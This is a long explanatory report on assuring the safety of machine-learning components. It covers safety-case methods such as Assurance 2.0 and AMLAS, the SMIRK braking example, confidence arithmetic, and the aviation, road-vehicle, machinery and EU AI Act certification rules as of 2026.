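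Assurance 2.0 concerns the reasoning within a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby developed it after seeing conventional safety cases work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020). It allows only a few kinds of argument step. In each step, the smaller claims and the side-claim must logically imply the larger claim, because a weaker link could hide a safety flaw. Developers must also search for objections until they are confident that no remaining objection could change the decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that practitioners must still set their own thresholds for confidence.

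A manufacturer of a driverless vehicle could use all three, but would still need a tolerable accident rate from somewhere else.

### SMIRK, a case that outsiders can check

The developers of SMIRK, the simulated braking system introduced earlier, published its code, data and complete AMLAS case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a deliberately narrow ODD: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line or stands still.

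When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5s network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder compresses and reconstructs that part of the image. A large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unlike the training data, so SMIRK permanently rejects the object and does not brake for it. This out-of-distribution check reduces needless braking, but if it wrongly rejects a pedestrian, the car fails to brake.

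Engineers who had not helped to develop the network tested it on three simulated people who were absent from the training data.

| Measure | Limit in the requirements | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

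The team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. For the last measure, however, they used a limit of 3%, and SMIRK fails the 1% limit in their own requirement.

The second problem in the detailed results is that the misses added by the check mostly involved one person. Of these 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, 2,546 were of a male construction worker. This may be because the training data contained only people in casual or business clothes. If he appears within 50 metres about as often as the other two people, as the scripted scenarios suggest, SMIRK misses him in roughly 9% of those images, compared with an average of 3.2%.

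SMIRK braked in all 25 complete driving scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. SMIRK never braked for the cones, cubes and other simple shapes in 13 further scenarios. Four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios included the construction worker, but none revealed the problem with him.

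The team could not show that any of this carries over to a real road, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The only objects besides pedestrians were simple shapes, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off below 10 metres. The industrial partners were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most records of who had contributed what, which a manufacturer seeking approval could not do.

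Paterson and colleagues cite another full AMLAS case, for a wildfire alert system. It addresses the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error, but demonstrates the adaptation only on a running example of a delivery vehicle.

### How much confidence the whole argument deserves

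Developers may be 95% confident in one claim and 80% in another, and an assessor wants to know how confident to be in the top claim. The obvious method, multiplying the confidences, gives 36% for 20 claims at 95% each. Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed multiplication, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend it for general use, because the result for the top claim is always very low and hardly reflects the structure of the argument.

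Multiplying confidence makes sense if every claim must hold and the doubts are independent, but not if two pieces of evidence support the same claim. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, only 5% × 10% = 0.5% doubt remains, and confidence rises to 99.5%. If the doubts overlap completely, confidence stays at 95%. The doubts left by road tests and simulations of a braking system could overlap in this way if both leave out the same kind of pedestrian.

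Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the 99.5% by their confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.6%, which is less than testing alone gives. If the side-claim concerns only independence, it is better to use the 95% for the case where the side-claim is false, which gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

Averages can mislead in the opposite direction. If 19 claims have 99% confidence and the twentieth, perhaps that the camera works at night, has 10%, the average is still almost 95%. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published scoring methods and found implausible results for nine of them. With one method, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

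Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should first reject any argument containing a claim they do not believe, and only then calculate a score. This rules out the worst examples, but the decision rests mainly on the assessors' judgement, with the score as a supplement. They still find numbers useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help most.

Even a high score can conceal a large risk. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in the argument for at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, but expects 10⁻³ per hour if the argument is wrong. The overall rate is

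0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

a hundred times the target. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

### What expires when the model changes

AMLAS applies its deployment stage to the first release and to every update. The amount of other evidence the developers have to replace depends on the change.

| Change | Evidence to replace or recheck | Evidence that usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
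| Retraining | Proofs about the network, test results, fault-injection results, and monitors based on its internal values | Hazard analysis, ODD, and proofs about a fallback that hold for any network output |
| New quantisation | Proofs without enough margin for the new rounding error, device tests, timing and fault-injection results | Data checks, training records, and tests of the original model as a reference |
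| New chip | Timing bounds, interference analysis, hardware failure rates and output comparisons | Proofs about the quantised network, if the new chip reproduces its arithmetic exactly |

Test results no longer apply after retraining, but the test data may be reused if the developers have not used it to guide the changes. A timing bound can also remain valid if the layers, number format and generated code stay the same.

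Continuous assurance means keeping the safety case up to date throughout the product's life. Developers link each piece of evidence to the model version, data and hardware it depends on, so that when one of these changes, they can see which claims they must re-examine. Scripts can then repeat tests and proofs automatically. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend reusable subcases for standard topics, which developers fill in with the details of each system.

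For small changes, engineers can also compare the old and new versions:

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the two versions disagree).

Measuring how often the old and new versions of a network disagree requires no labels, so cars could run both on ordinary journeys while only the old one controls the brakes. If the two agree on all of 29,956 independent inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one input in 10,000. If we are also 95% confident that the old version fails on fewer than one in 10,000, we can be at least 90% confident that the new one fails on fewer than two in 10,000. This method suits requantisation better than retraining, since developers usually retrain a network to change its answers.

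A safety case may need revision even when the model stays the same. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for prostate cancer diagnosis that correctly found cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The original analysis had missed this hazard, which was discovered when clinics used the tool. The developers had to return to the hazard analysis, although the model had not changed. According to the same paper, it remains an open question how to keep requirements and evidence valid throughout a product's life.

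### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics object that a team writing a safety case will look for evidence that the system is safe and explain away the rest. They also fear that developers will fill in templates without thinking, a habit that safety cases were meant to replace. The SMIRK safety case gives some support to both concerns. It contains all 34 items that AMLAS then required, but the team accepted a result that violated one of their own limits.

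Assurance 2.0 uses defeaters, which are explicit reasons to doubt the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its support. For example, "SMIRK misses construction workers" would rebut the claim that it detects pedestrians whatever their appearance. "The annotators overlooked the same pedestrians as the network" would undercut a measured miss rate. Developers must refute each defeater, fix the problem, or show that the remaining risk is negligible and accept it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. These methods work only if someone has a reason to search hard for defeaters, and developers have an interest in finding few.

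Independent assessors have less reason than developers to protect the product. Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to review the developers' case rather than rebuild it, and to commission their own analyses where necessary. UL 4600 also covers independent assessment, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. An assessor who sees only the summary tables would still miss the construction worker, so access to detailed results matters as much as independence.

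Field data provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the argument. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which measure whether claims in the case hold in practice. Koopman (2021) gives examples such as missed-detection rates and how often several sensors fail together. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes using such indicators to update confidence in the argument during operation.

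If 100,000 cars with the braking system each drive for an hour a day, at a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, the manufacturer should expect about one miss every 100 days. Four in one month would be strong evidence against the claimed rate, but people might already have been hurt. Less serious events can give earlier warning. For example, the car could record each time the radar tracks an object for a second before the camera recognises it as a pedestrian. If this happens more often than assumed in the safety case, the manufacturer can act before an accident. The car would not record a pedestrian missed by both sensors, so the manufacturer also needs reports from drivers and accident investigators.

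## What aviation authorities accept

For an aircraft, a public authority has to accept the safety argument. As of late 2026, neither the European regulator EASA nor the American FAA has final rules for trained neural networks. Both will consider networks that stay fixed after delivery and whose failure would have limited consequences. Applicants negotiate the evidence for each project. Meanwhile, EASA is drafting regulations, and an industry committee is finishing a standard that both authorities could recognise.

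### EASA's levels and objectives

EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how much they leave to the user, with three levels for systems that affect decisions and a level 0 for systems that only process information in the background.

| AI level | Role of the system | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Supports a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides | A display suggests a cruising altitude |
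| 2: teaming | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system changes the route while the pilot supervises |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone chooses its own landing site |

The AI level is separate from the design assurance level (DAL), which depends on the harm a failure could cause. A system that advises on cruising altitude and a camera that guides a pilot to the runway could both be Level 1, but wrong guidance near the ground is far more dangerous. EASA uses both scales to decide which objectives an applicant must meet.

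EASA sets out the objectives in a series of concept papers. It published the Level 1 paper in December 2021 and added Level 2 in March 2024. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge).

EASA describes the 2024 objectives as usable but not definitive guidance, but it can make such objectives binding on an individual project. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition that supplements the rules for small aeroplanes, requires applicants to show that they meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper. EASA issued it after manufacturers proposed aircraft systems containing neural networks. Its legal reason was that the existing rules did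 not adequately cover explainability or the ethical assessment of AI.

Much of the guidance concerns learning assurance, the planned actions that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the learning process. EASA arranges these actions in a W-shaped process. Conventional aviation engineering follows a V, in which engineers work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code and back up through the tests. The W adds a second V for learning. EASA traces it to a joint project with the Swiss company Daedalean, which reported in March 2020. For a camera that detects other aircraft, the work would run roughly like this:

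1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain (ODD), for example daylight with a minimum visibility.
2. They collect and label pictures, check them against the ODD, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train several models and choose one.
4. They verify the chosen model on the test set.
5. They convert it for the aircraft's computer and show that it still behaves like the trained model.
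6. They verify the component on that computer and then in the complete system.

Verifying the trained model can expose poor data or poor training, and verifying it again on the aircraft's computer can expose faults from converting it to run there.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under objective LM-04, applicants should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, meaning limits on how much worse the model could perform on new data. The MLEAP project found that theoretical bounds are often too loose for deep networks, so applicants will usually need independent test data. With 10,000 independent pictures of aircraft, the simple formula given earlier gives a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. If a detector misses 0.5% of the aircraft in this test, the upper bound on its miss rate is therefore 1.7%.

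LM-06 requires applicants to document every transformation between the trained model and the device, and to show that none degrades the model's behaviour. If the requirement allows the detector to miss 2% of aircraft, the bound of 1.7% leaves 0.3 percentage points for errors introduced by the conversion. The converted network still meets the requirement if its answers differ from the original's on at most 0.3% of pictures containing aircraft. Changing the processor later requires a new impact analysis, because the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

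Applicants who want credit for a reliable training process must also qualify the training tools. EASA prefers that they rely on those tools as little as possible and focus on the fixed model installed on the aircraft. Whether developers must qualify an AI tool used on the ground also depends on how much they rely on its output. A neural network that proposes labels may need no qualification if people independently check every label, but developers who use unchecked labels in safety-related work must qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

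The pilot also needs enough explanation to use the output. A traffic detector might mark the other aircraft on the camera picture so the pilot can see what triggered the warning. EASA cautions that placing a person in the loop is not enough and expects applicants to plan for training, alerts, override and recovery. It also wants the system to record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

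### The European rules still in draft

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposed regulation on AI. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2).

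EASA's first AI proposal contains only half of the planned rules. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, will apply the general framework to the regulations for individual aviation domains. Until EASA adopts the second proposal, a manufacturer can read the general specifications but not how they apply to the approval of a particular product.

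Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave the consultation period as three months, but comments closed a month later than that, in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In September, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments, and AVweb described the second, domain-specific proposal as still to come. EASA's summary of its AI work for an aviation conference that month included the first proposal and the draft concept paper but not the second proposal. As of September 2026, applicants therefore did not know which objections EASA would accept and still had to rely on the concept papers and project-specific conditions.

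### The draft industry standard

EASA's objectives describe what applicants must show but leave much of the method open. The joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee that wrote the 2021 gap analysis is drafting a standard for that method, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft as of August 2025.

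The central concept is the machine learning constituent, a learned component that contains one or more models and that engineers assess as a single entity. It can contain several software and hardware items or form part of one item. Its boundary matters because a network with correct weights can still fail, for example if the aircraft's software scales camera images differently from the training software.

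The standard adds a layer between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware, which stay as they are. DO-178C, for example, still applies to the code that implements the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that tests of individual software or hardware items cannot show whether the implemented model matches the trained one. Engineers have to check this in the integrated software or system.

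The first issue of the standard allows only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples and freeze it before delivery. It does not cover information security or human factors. Applicants must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above DAL C. The committee presents this limit as a safeguard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

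One slide states that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The next points reconcile this with statistical performance by explaining that safety depends on performance thresholds and accepted errors. A detector that is allowed to miss 2% of aircraft can therefore be "correct" even when it misses one. The system around it has to make that miss tolerable.

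The first SAE ballot on the draft ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation in August, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's status page, still listed the standard, ED-324, as a draft. The new target was 31 December 2026, a year later than the target on an older version of the page.

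Even if the committee meets the new date, applicants will have to wait for the supporting information, worked use cases and a gap analysis for reinforcement learning, which EUROCAE expects only by the end of June 2027. The authorities also have to recognise the standard in their own guidance, as they did with DO-178C, before applicants can rely on it as an accepted method.

### The FAA's route and the Collins agreement

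The FAA started from individual applications instead of a general framework. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Under the roadmap, applicants use the existing certification process where it works and propose new methods only where it does not. The FAA wants to begin with "learned" models, which stay fixed in service, and postpone work on models that continue to learn. It also wants to gain experience with low-criticality functions and in lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

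When a project raises a question that existing guidance does not answer, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper. The paper records the problem and the agreed means of compliance, which is how the applicant will show that the product meets the regulations.

Collins Aerospace used this route for Recommended Cruise Level, its altitude adviser, in which a small network replaces a heavy calculation. The function has DAL D because it only advises the pilot. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that Kyle Ford of Collins said on a panel that the company was trying to test the certification path rather than offer a new capability. The work with the FAA took over a year.

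Collins began with a white paper that covered three subjects:

- The network's design, intended use and ODD.
- The training data, how the team collected and prepared it, and the training procedure with its tools and settings.
- Test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy, reliability and the advisory function.

The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness regulations. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several technical standard orders (the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of aircraft equipment). The FAA did not relax the requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

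The agreement settles what Collins has to show, but does not approve a product. Collins still has to produce the evidence for the actual equipment and obtain the FAA's authorisation, and installing the equipment in an aircraft also needs approval. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the FAA has authorised equipment containing the network.

The case is a useful precedent, but it is easy to overestimate because it has two advantages that a camera at Level C lacks. Collins can use the old algorithm to generate as many labelled tests as it wants, and the traceability problem does not arise at Level D.

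### Early applicants

Daedalean took on a harder task with PilotEye, which uses a neural network to search camera images for airborne hazards, from birds to helicopters. It is meant to help a single pilot in a small aircraft notice other traffic. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected certification by early 2025.

That date passed, and later forecasts gave later dates. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that EASA's first formal AI approvals were due by the end of that year. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, from June 2026, cites an EASA manager's forecast that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. The note does not name PilotEye or report an approval, and EASA mentioned no certified product in its September summary.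 The public record therefore supports calling PilotEye a candidate for approval, but not a certified precedent.

Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names another candidate, a system that warns pilots when they might overrun the runway. Dubois expected it to be certified before traffic detection. Other developers have described their work without reporting an approval. Joby Aviation's autonomous flight system uses machine learning for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and conventional methods for everything else. An aircraft with this system has stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway.

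Evans reports that Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a system that detects other aircraft. Collecting such data is expensive. Because the encounters were used for training, they cannot count as independent test evidence. If the company had instead kept all 17,000 for testing and the detector had passed every one, the company could have claimed with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than about one aircraft in 5,700, provided the encounters were independent.

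### Process or finished model

Both authorities have reservations about ED-324. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes process over the deployed model. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence. The right-hand column of the table below gives possible evidence for an aircraft detector.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Possible evidence |
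|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the development data | Missed and false detections on labelled pictures |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the ODD | Separate tests in daylight and at night |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | An upper bound from independent flights |
| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, in statistical terms | Confidence limits for the estimated distance |
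| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | Robustness proofs or tests with added noise |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values | Counts for each combination of conditions |

EASA is mainly concerned about time, because it needs the standard to support the rules it is writing under the AI Act. It also insists that the standard continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, follow the component from end to end, and reflect practice from several kinds of project. Removing the development process from the standard to satisfy the FAA would leave EASA without the method its objectives require.

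The FAA's concern is reasonable because a developer might document every data set, have two people check each label and still produce a detector that misses 5% of aircraft against bright clouds. Only a test of the finished model in those conditions would reveal the weakness.

A good test result can be misleading if the developers compared many models on the same test set and kept the best. An assessor can discover this only from the development records, so a measured error rate needs to be supported by evidence of how the model was developed.

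The positions are closer than the dispute suggests. The committee describes its approach as performance-based, EASA's LM-04 requires a measured property of the model, and the FAA asks whether the data are complete. They have not settled how much a well-documented process should count when the measurements are weak. The FAA has the better argument on that point for now, because no service record yet links a particular learning process to a low failure rate.

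If EASA's rules arrive before an accepted standard, applicants will have objectives without an agreed way to meet them. If only one authority accepts the standard, manufacturers will have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for such manufacturers, warn that this could make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft. They propose joint pilot projects and mutual recognition under the existing safety agreement between the US and the EU. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation.

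### What it would take to go above DAL C

The committee has no agreed guidance for DAL A or B, and EASA initially accepts only applications whose learned components are below DAL B. The draft third concept paper covers Level 3, but this limit remains, since a highly autonomous drone flying over empty land may still have a low DAL.

The usual failure-rate targets for large aircraft show how much harder the next step is. The table uses the earlier formula for failure-free testing at 95% confidence and assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

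| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Authorities do not require such a test for conventional software because they accept requirements, traceability and structural coverage instead. Applicants have no such substitute for a trained network. Testing could at least come near the target at Level C, but at Levels A and B an applicant would need another kind of evidence.

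For a small network with a few numerical inputs, that evidence could be a proof. The applicant would need a specification that covers the whole ODD, not just the areas around selected test points, and a verifier whose results an independent program can check. The proof would have to account for the rounding and number formats of the aircraft's computer. A timing bound and protection against hardware faults would complete the case. The ForMuLA project showed that formal methods can support some of EASA's objectives, but no authority has yet published a complete set of proof-based evidence it would accept at these levels.

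A camera network has no such specification, so the applicant would have to prevent the network's errors from causing the hazard. A conventional monitor and fallback, developed to DAL A or B, could do this where independent sensors can detect the danger in time. EASA does not lower the assurance level just because the network is part of a larger system. The applicant would have to show that the protection works whatever the network outputs, and that the fallback is safe in every phase of flight.

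Service experience at lower levels could also help, and the FAA's step-by-step approach depends on it. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 30 million hours in ten years. That would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour only if the network and operating conditions stayed the same and someone noticed and reported every failure. A pilot who ignores a poor altitude suggestion may never report it. Ten years of reliable altitude suggestions would also provide very little evidence about a camera system that detects other aircraft.

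## What road, machinery and medical rules accept

According to the National Academies, the FAA usually takes part in a project from early in its development, while NHTSA, the American road safety agency, more often becomes involved near the end. Outside aviation, manufacturers and private certification bodies do more of the assessment. None of the rules and standards described below bans trained networks from safety functions or sets a maximum error rate for them, so manufacturers have to choose and justify that rate.

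### One missed pedestrian under three road standards

Suppose the braking camera misses a pedestrian in a dark coat. Which standard applies depends on the cause.

| Cause of the miss | Standard | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A bit flip corrupts a stored weight | ISO 26262 | Error-correcting memory |
| A programming error darkens every picture before it reaches the network | ISO 26262 | Code review and tests |
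| The camera works as designed but cannot make out a dark coat on an unlit road | ISO 21448 | A second sensor, or a lower speed limit at night |
| The training data contained too few dark coats | ISO 21448 for the hazard, ISO/PAS 8800 for the data and the model | More data, retraining and new tests |

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. Its hardware metrics limit how often a chip fault may cause the system to miss an obstacle, and its software requirements are meant to prevent programming errors. If a neural network misses an obstacle and the car does not brake, this is not a malfunction under the standard as long as every weight is stored correctly and every instruction runs as written.

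ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers this second situation. It deals with hazards from foreseeable misuse and from a design that is not good enough for the conditions. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. When a hazard is known, such as dark coats on unlit roads, they change the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. They use driving and simulation to search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, such as the person carrying a mattress. The manufacturer decides when it has searched enough, so the statistical limits described earlier apply in full.

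The boundary between the two standards is blurred for a trained network. If annotators overlooked people in dark coats, an engineer could call the result a systematic fault in development or a performance limit of the finished network. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers both kinds of failure in AI systems for road vehicles, so engineers don't have to settle which one it is. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle and manage the data sets through a separate life cycle. They then test the model, analyse the causes of its errors, plan how to monitor it in use and combine the evidence in an assurance argument. In the dark coat example, they would need a limit on the miss rate at night, enough night pictures to measure it, and a reason why that limit makes the car safe enough. This work closely resembles building an AMLAS safety case.

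ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and it has no legal force. There is no public record of a road authority requiring it for approval. It matters mainly because car makers can require their suppliers to follow it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, while European authorities approve each vehicle type.

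Much of that approval rests on tests of the whole vehicle. The National Academies compare UN Regulation 157, on automatic lane keeping, to a driving test, because a car has to pass standardised scenarios. Such tests catch bad systems but provide little evidence about rare failures. If a car brakes for a pedestrian dummy in all 50 independent runs, the result is evidence only that the failure probability is below about 6% for that dummy on that track. The committee also considers test tracks too limited on their own and wants realistic simulations alongside them. It would prefer manufacturers to demonstrate safety before wide use rather than have authorities investigate after accidents.

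### Classifying AI in industrial equipment

IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard for industry, was written for conventional software. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) notes that mature functional safety standards did not yet deal with AI and that some explicitly forbade it. It classifies AI components by how they are used (their usage level) and by how well existing methods can assure them. An automatic forklift could contain components at every usage level.

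| Level | Use of AI | Example on a forklift |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to decide automatically | A network detects people and applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network diagnoses worn brakes |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes part of the braking program |
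| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes part of a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network plans the route |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect | A network counts pallets on an isolated computer |

The technology class expresses what developers can show about the component:

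- Class I: they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. A small network that replaces a short table might qualify, because they can check every entry.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can give the component the properties it needs.
- Class III: no known set of methods can do so.

The braking network is at Level A1. It cannot be in Class I, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Whether it belongs in Class II or Class III depends on the performance claimed for it. Tests on a few hundred people might support a miss rate of 1% in a well-lit warehouse, and if a scanner covers the remaining risk, Class II is defensible. If the network alone had to keep dangerous failures below one in 10⁸ hours, no available method could show that it did, which suggests Class III.

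The route planner may use the same kind of network, but it is at Level C if a conventional laser scanner stops the forklift before it hits anyone. The planner's errors still matter because they determine how often the scanner has to act. If the scanner fails on one demand in 10,000 and the planner steers towards a person once a month, the scanner will fail to prevent a collision about once in 830 years. At ten such errors a day, it will fail about once in 1,000 days.

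The ISO/IEC report covers only AI used in or for safety functions, not AI that makes a machine inherently safer or informs its users. Because it is only a technical report, it describes methods without requiring any, and two assessors could reasonably put the same network in different classes.

Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to add requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI experts and functional safety experts is writing it. The National Academies expect it to become a foundation for later standards on industrial equipment, machinery, process control and road vehicles. The series was still in development in October 2026. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application, and the comment period for its committee draft had closed on 11 April. Experts can still change the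 technical content at this early stage, so manufacturers can use the drafts for orientation but cannot claim compliance with a finished specification.

### When European law requires a notified body

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. European law treats such a forklift as a machine. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes motor vehicles, so the forklift's camera would fall under different rules in a car.

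For most machines, the manufacturer can assess conformity itself. For a few high-risk categories, it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The European Parliament counts six such categories, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) also lists machinery with embedded systems of this kind. Legally, a safety component is one sold separately, so the machinery category covers systems that a manufacturer builds into its own machines. A forklift maker can therefore need a notified body whether it buys the braking network as a product or builds its own.

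The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only models that keep learning in service, which are rare in safety functions. Intertek (2025) argues that it also covers models that learned in development and then stayed fixed. Intertek sells certification and would gain customers from this broader reading. The narrower reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the term, since a fixed network does not evolve. However, the main reason for requiring an outside check is that nobody wrote down what the network should do, and this is equally true of a fixed network, so the broader reading fits the rule's purpose better.

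The European Commission is preparing a guide that could settle whether manufacturers may assess fixed networks themselves. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters came out in October 2026 and that the expert group approved them on 5 November. They did not include the draft on AI safety functions because the editors had not fully agreed on it. Even the finished guide will not be legally binding. Until it appears, a manufacturer that does its own assessment risks having to repeat the work with a notified body.

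The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law already requires third-party assessment of that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that including an AI safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use third-party assessment. However, where a product law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements.

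The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system used only for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that sorts damaged boxes is therefore excluded unless its errors could make a robot arm hit a worker. Ståhl and Romani, of the European Trade Union Confederation, fear that further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. An emergency brake clearly qualifies under the current text because its purpose is to prevent injury.

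| Component | Does it need a notified body? |
|---|---|
| Network that brakes a forklift and continues to learn | Yes, under the Machinery Regulation |
| The same network with fixed weights | Disputed |
| Network that plans the forklift's route, with a conventional scanner as protection | Not because of the network |
| Braking camera in a car | The Machinery Regulation does not apply, and vehicle approval rules do |
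| Network in a medical device | If the medical device rules require one for that device |

### Postponed dates and missing standards

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, mainly because the standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as biometric identification (originally 2 August 2026) |
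| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation |

The 20 January date for machinery did not move. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* traces it to a correction published in July 2023.

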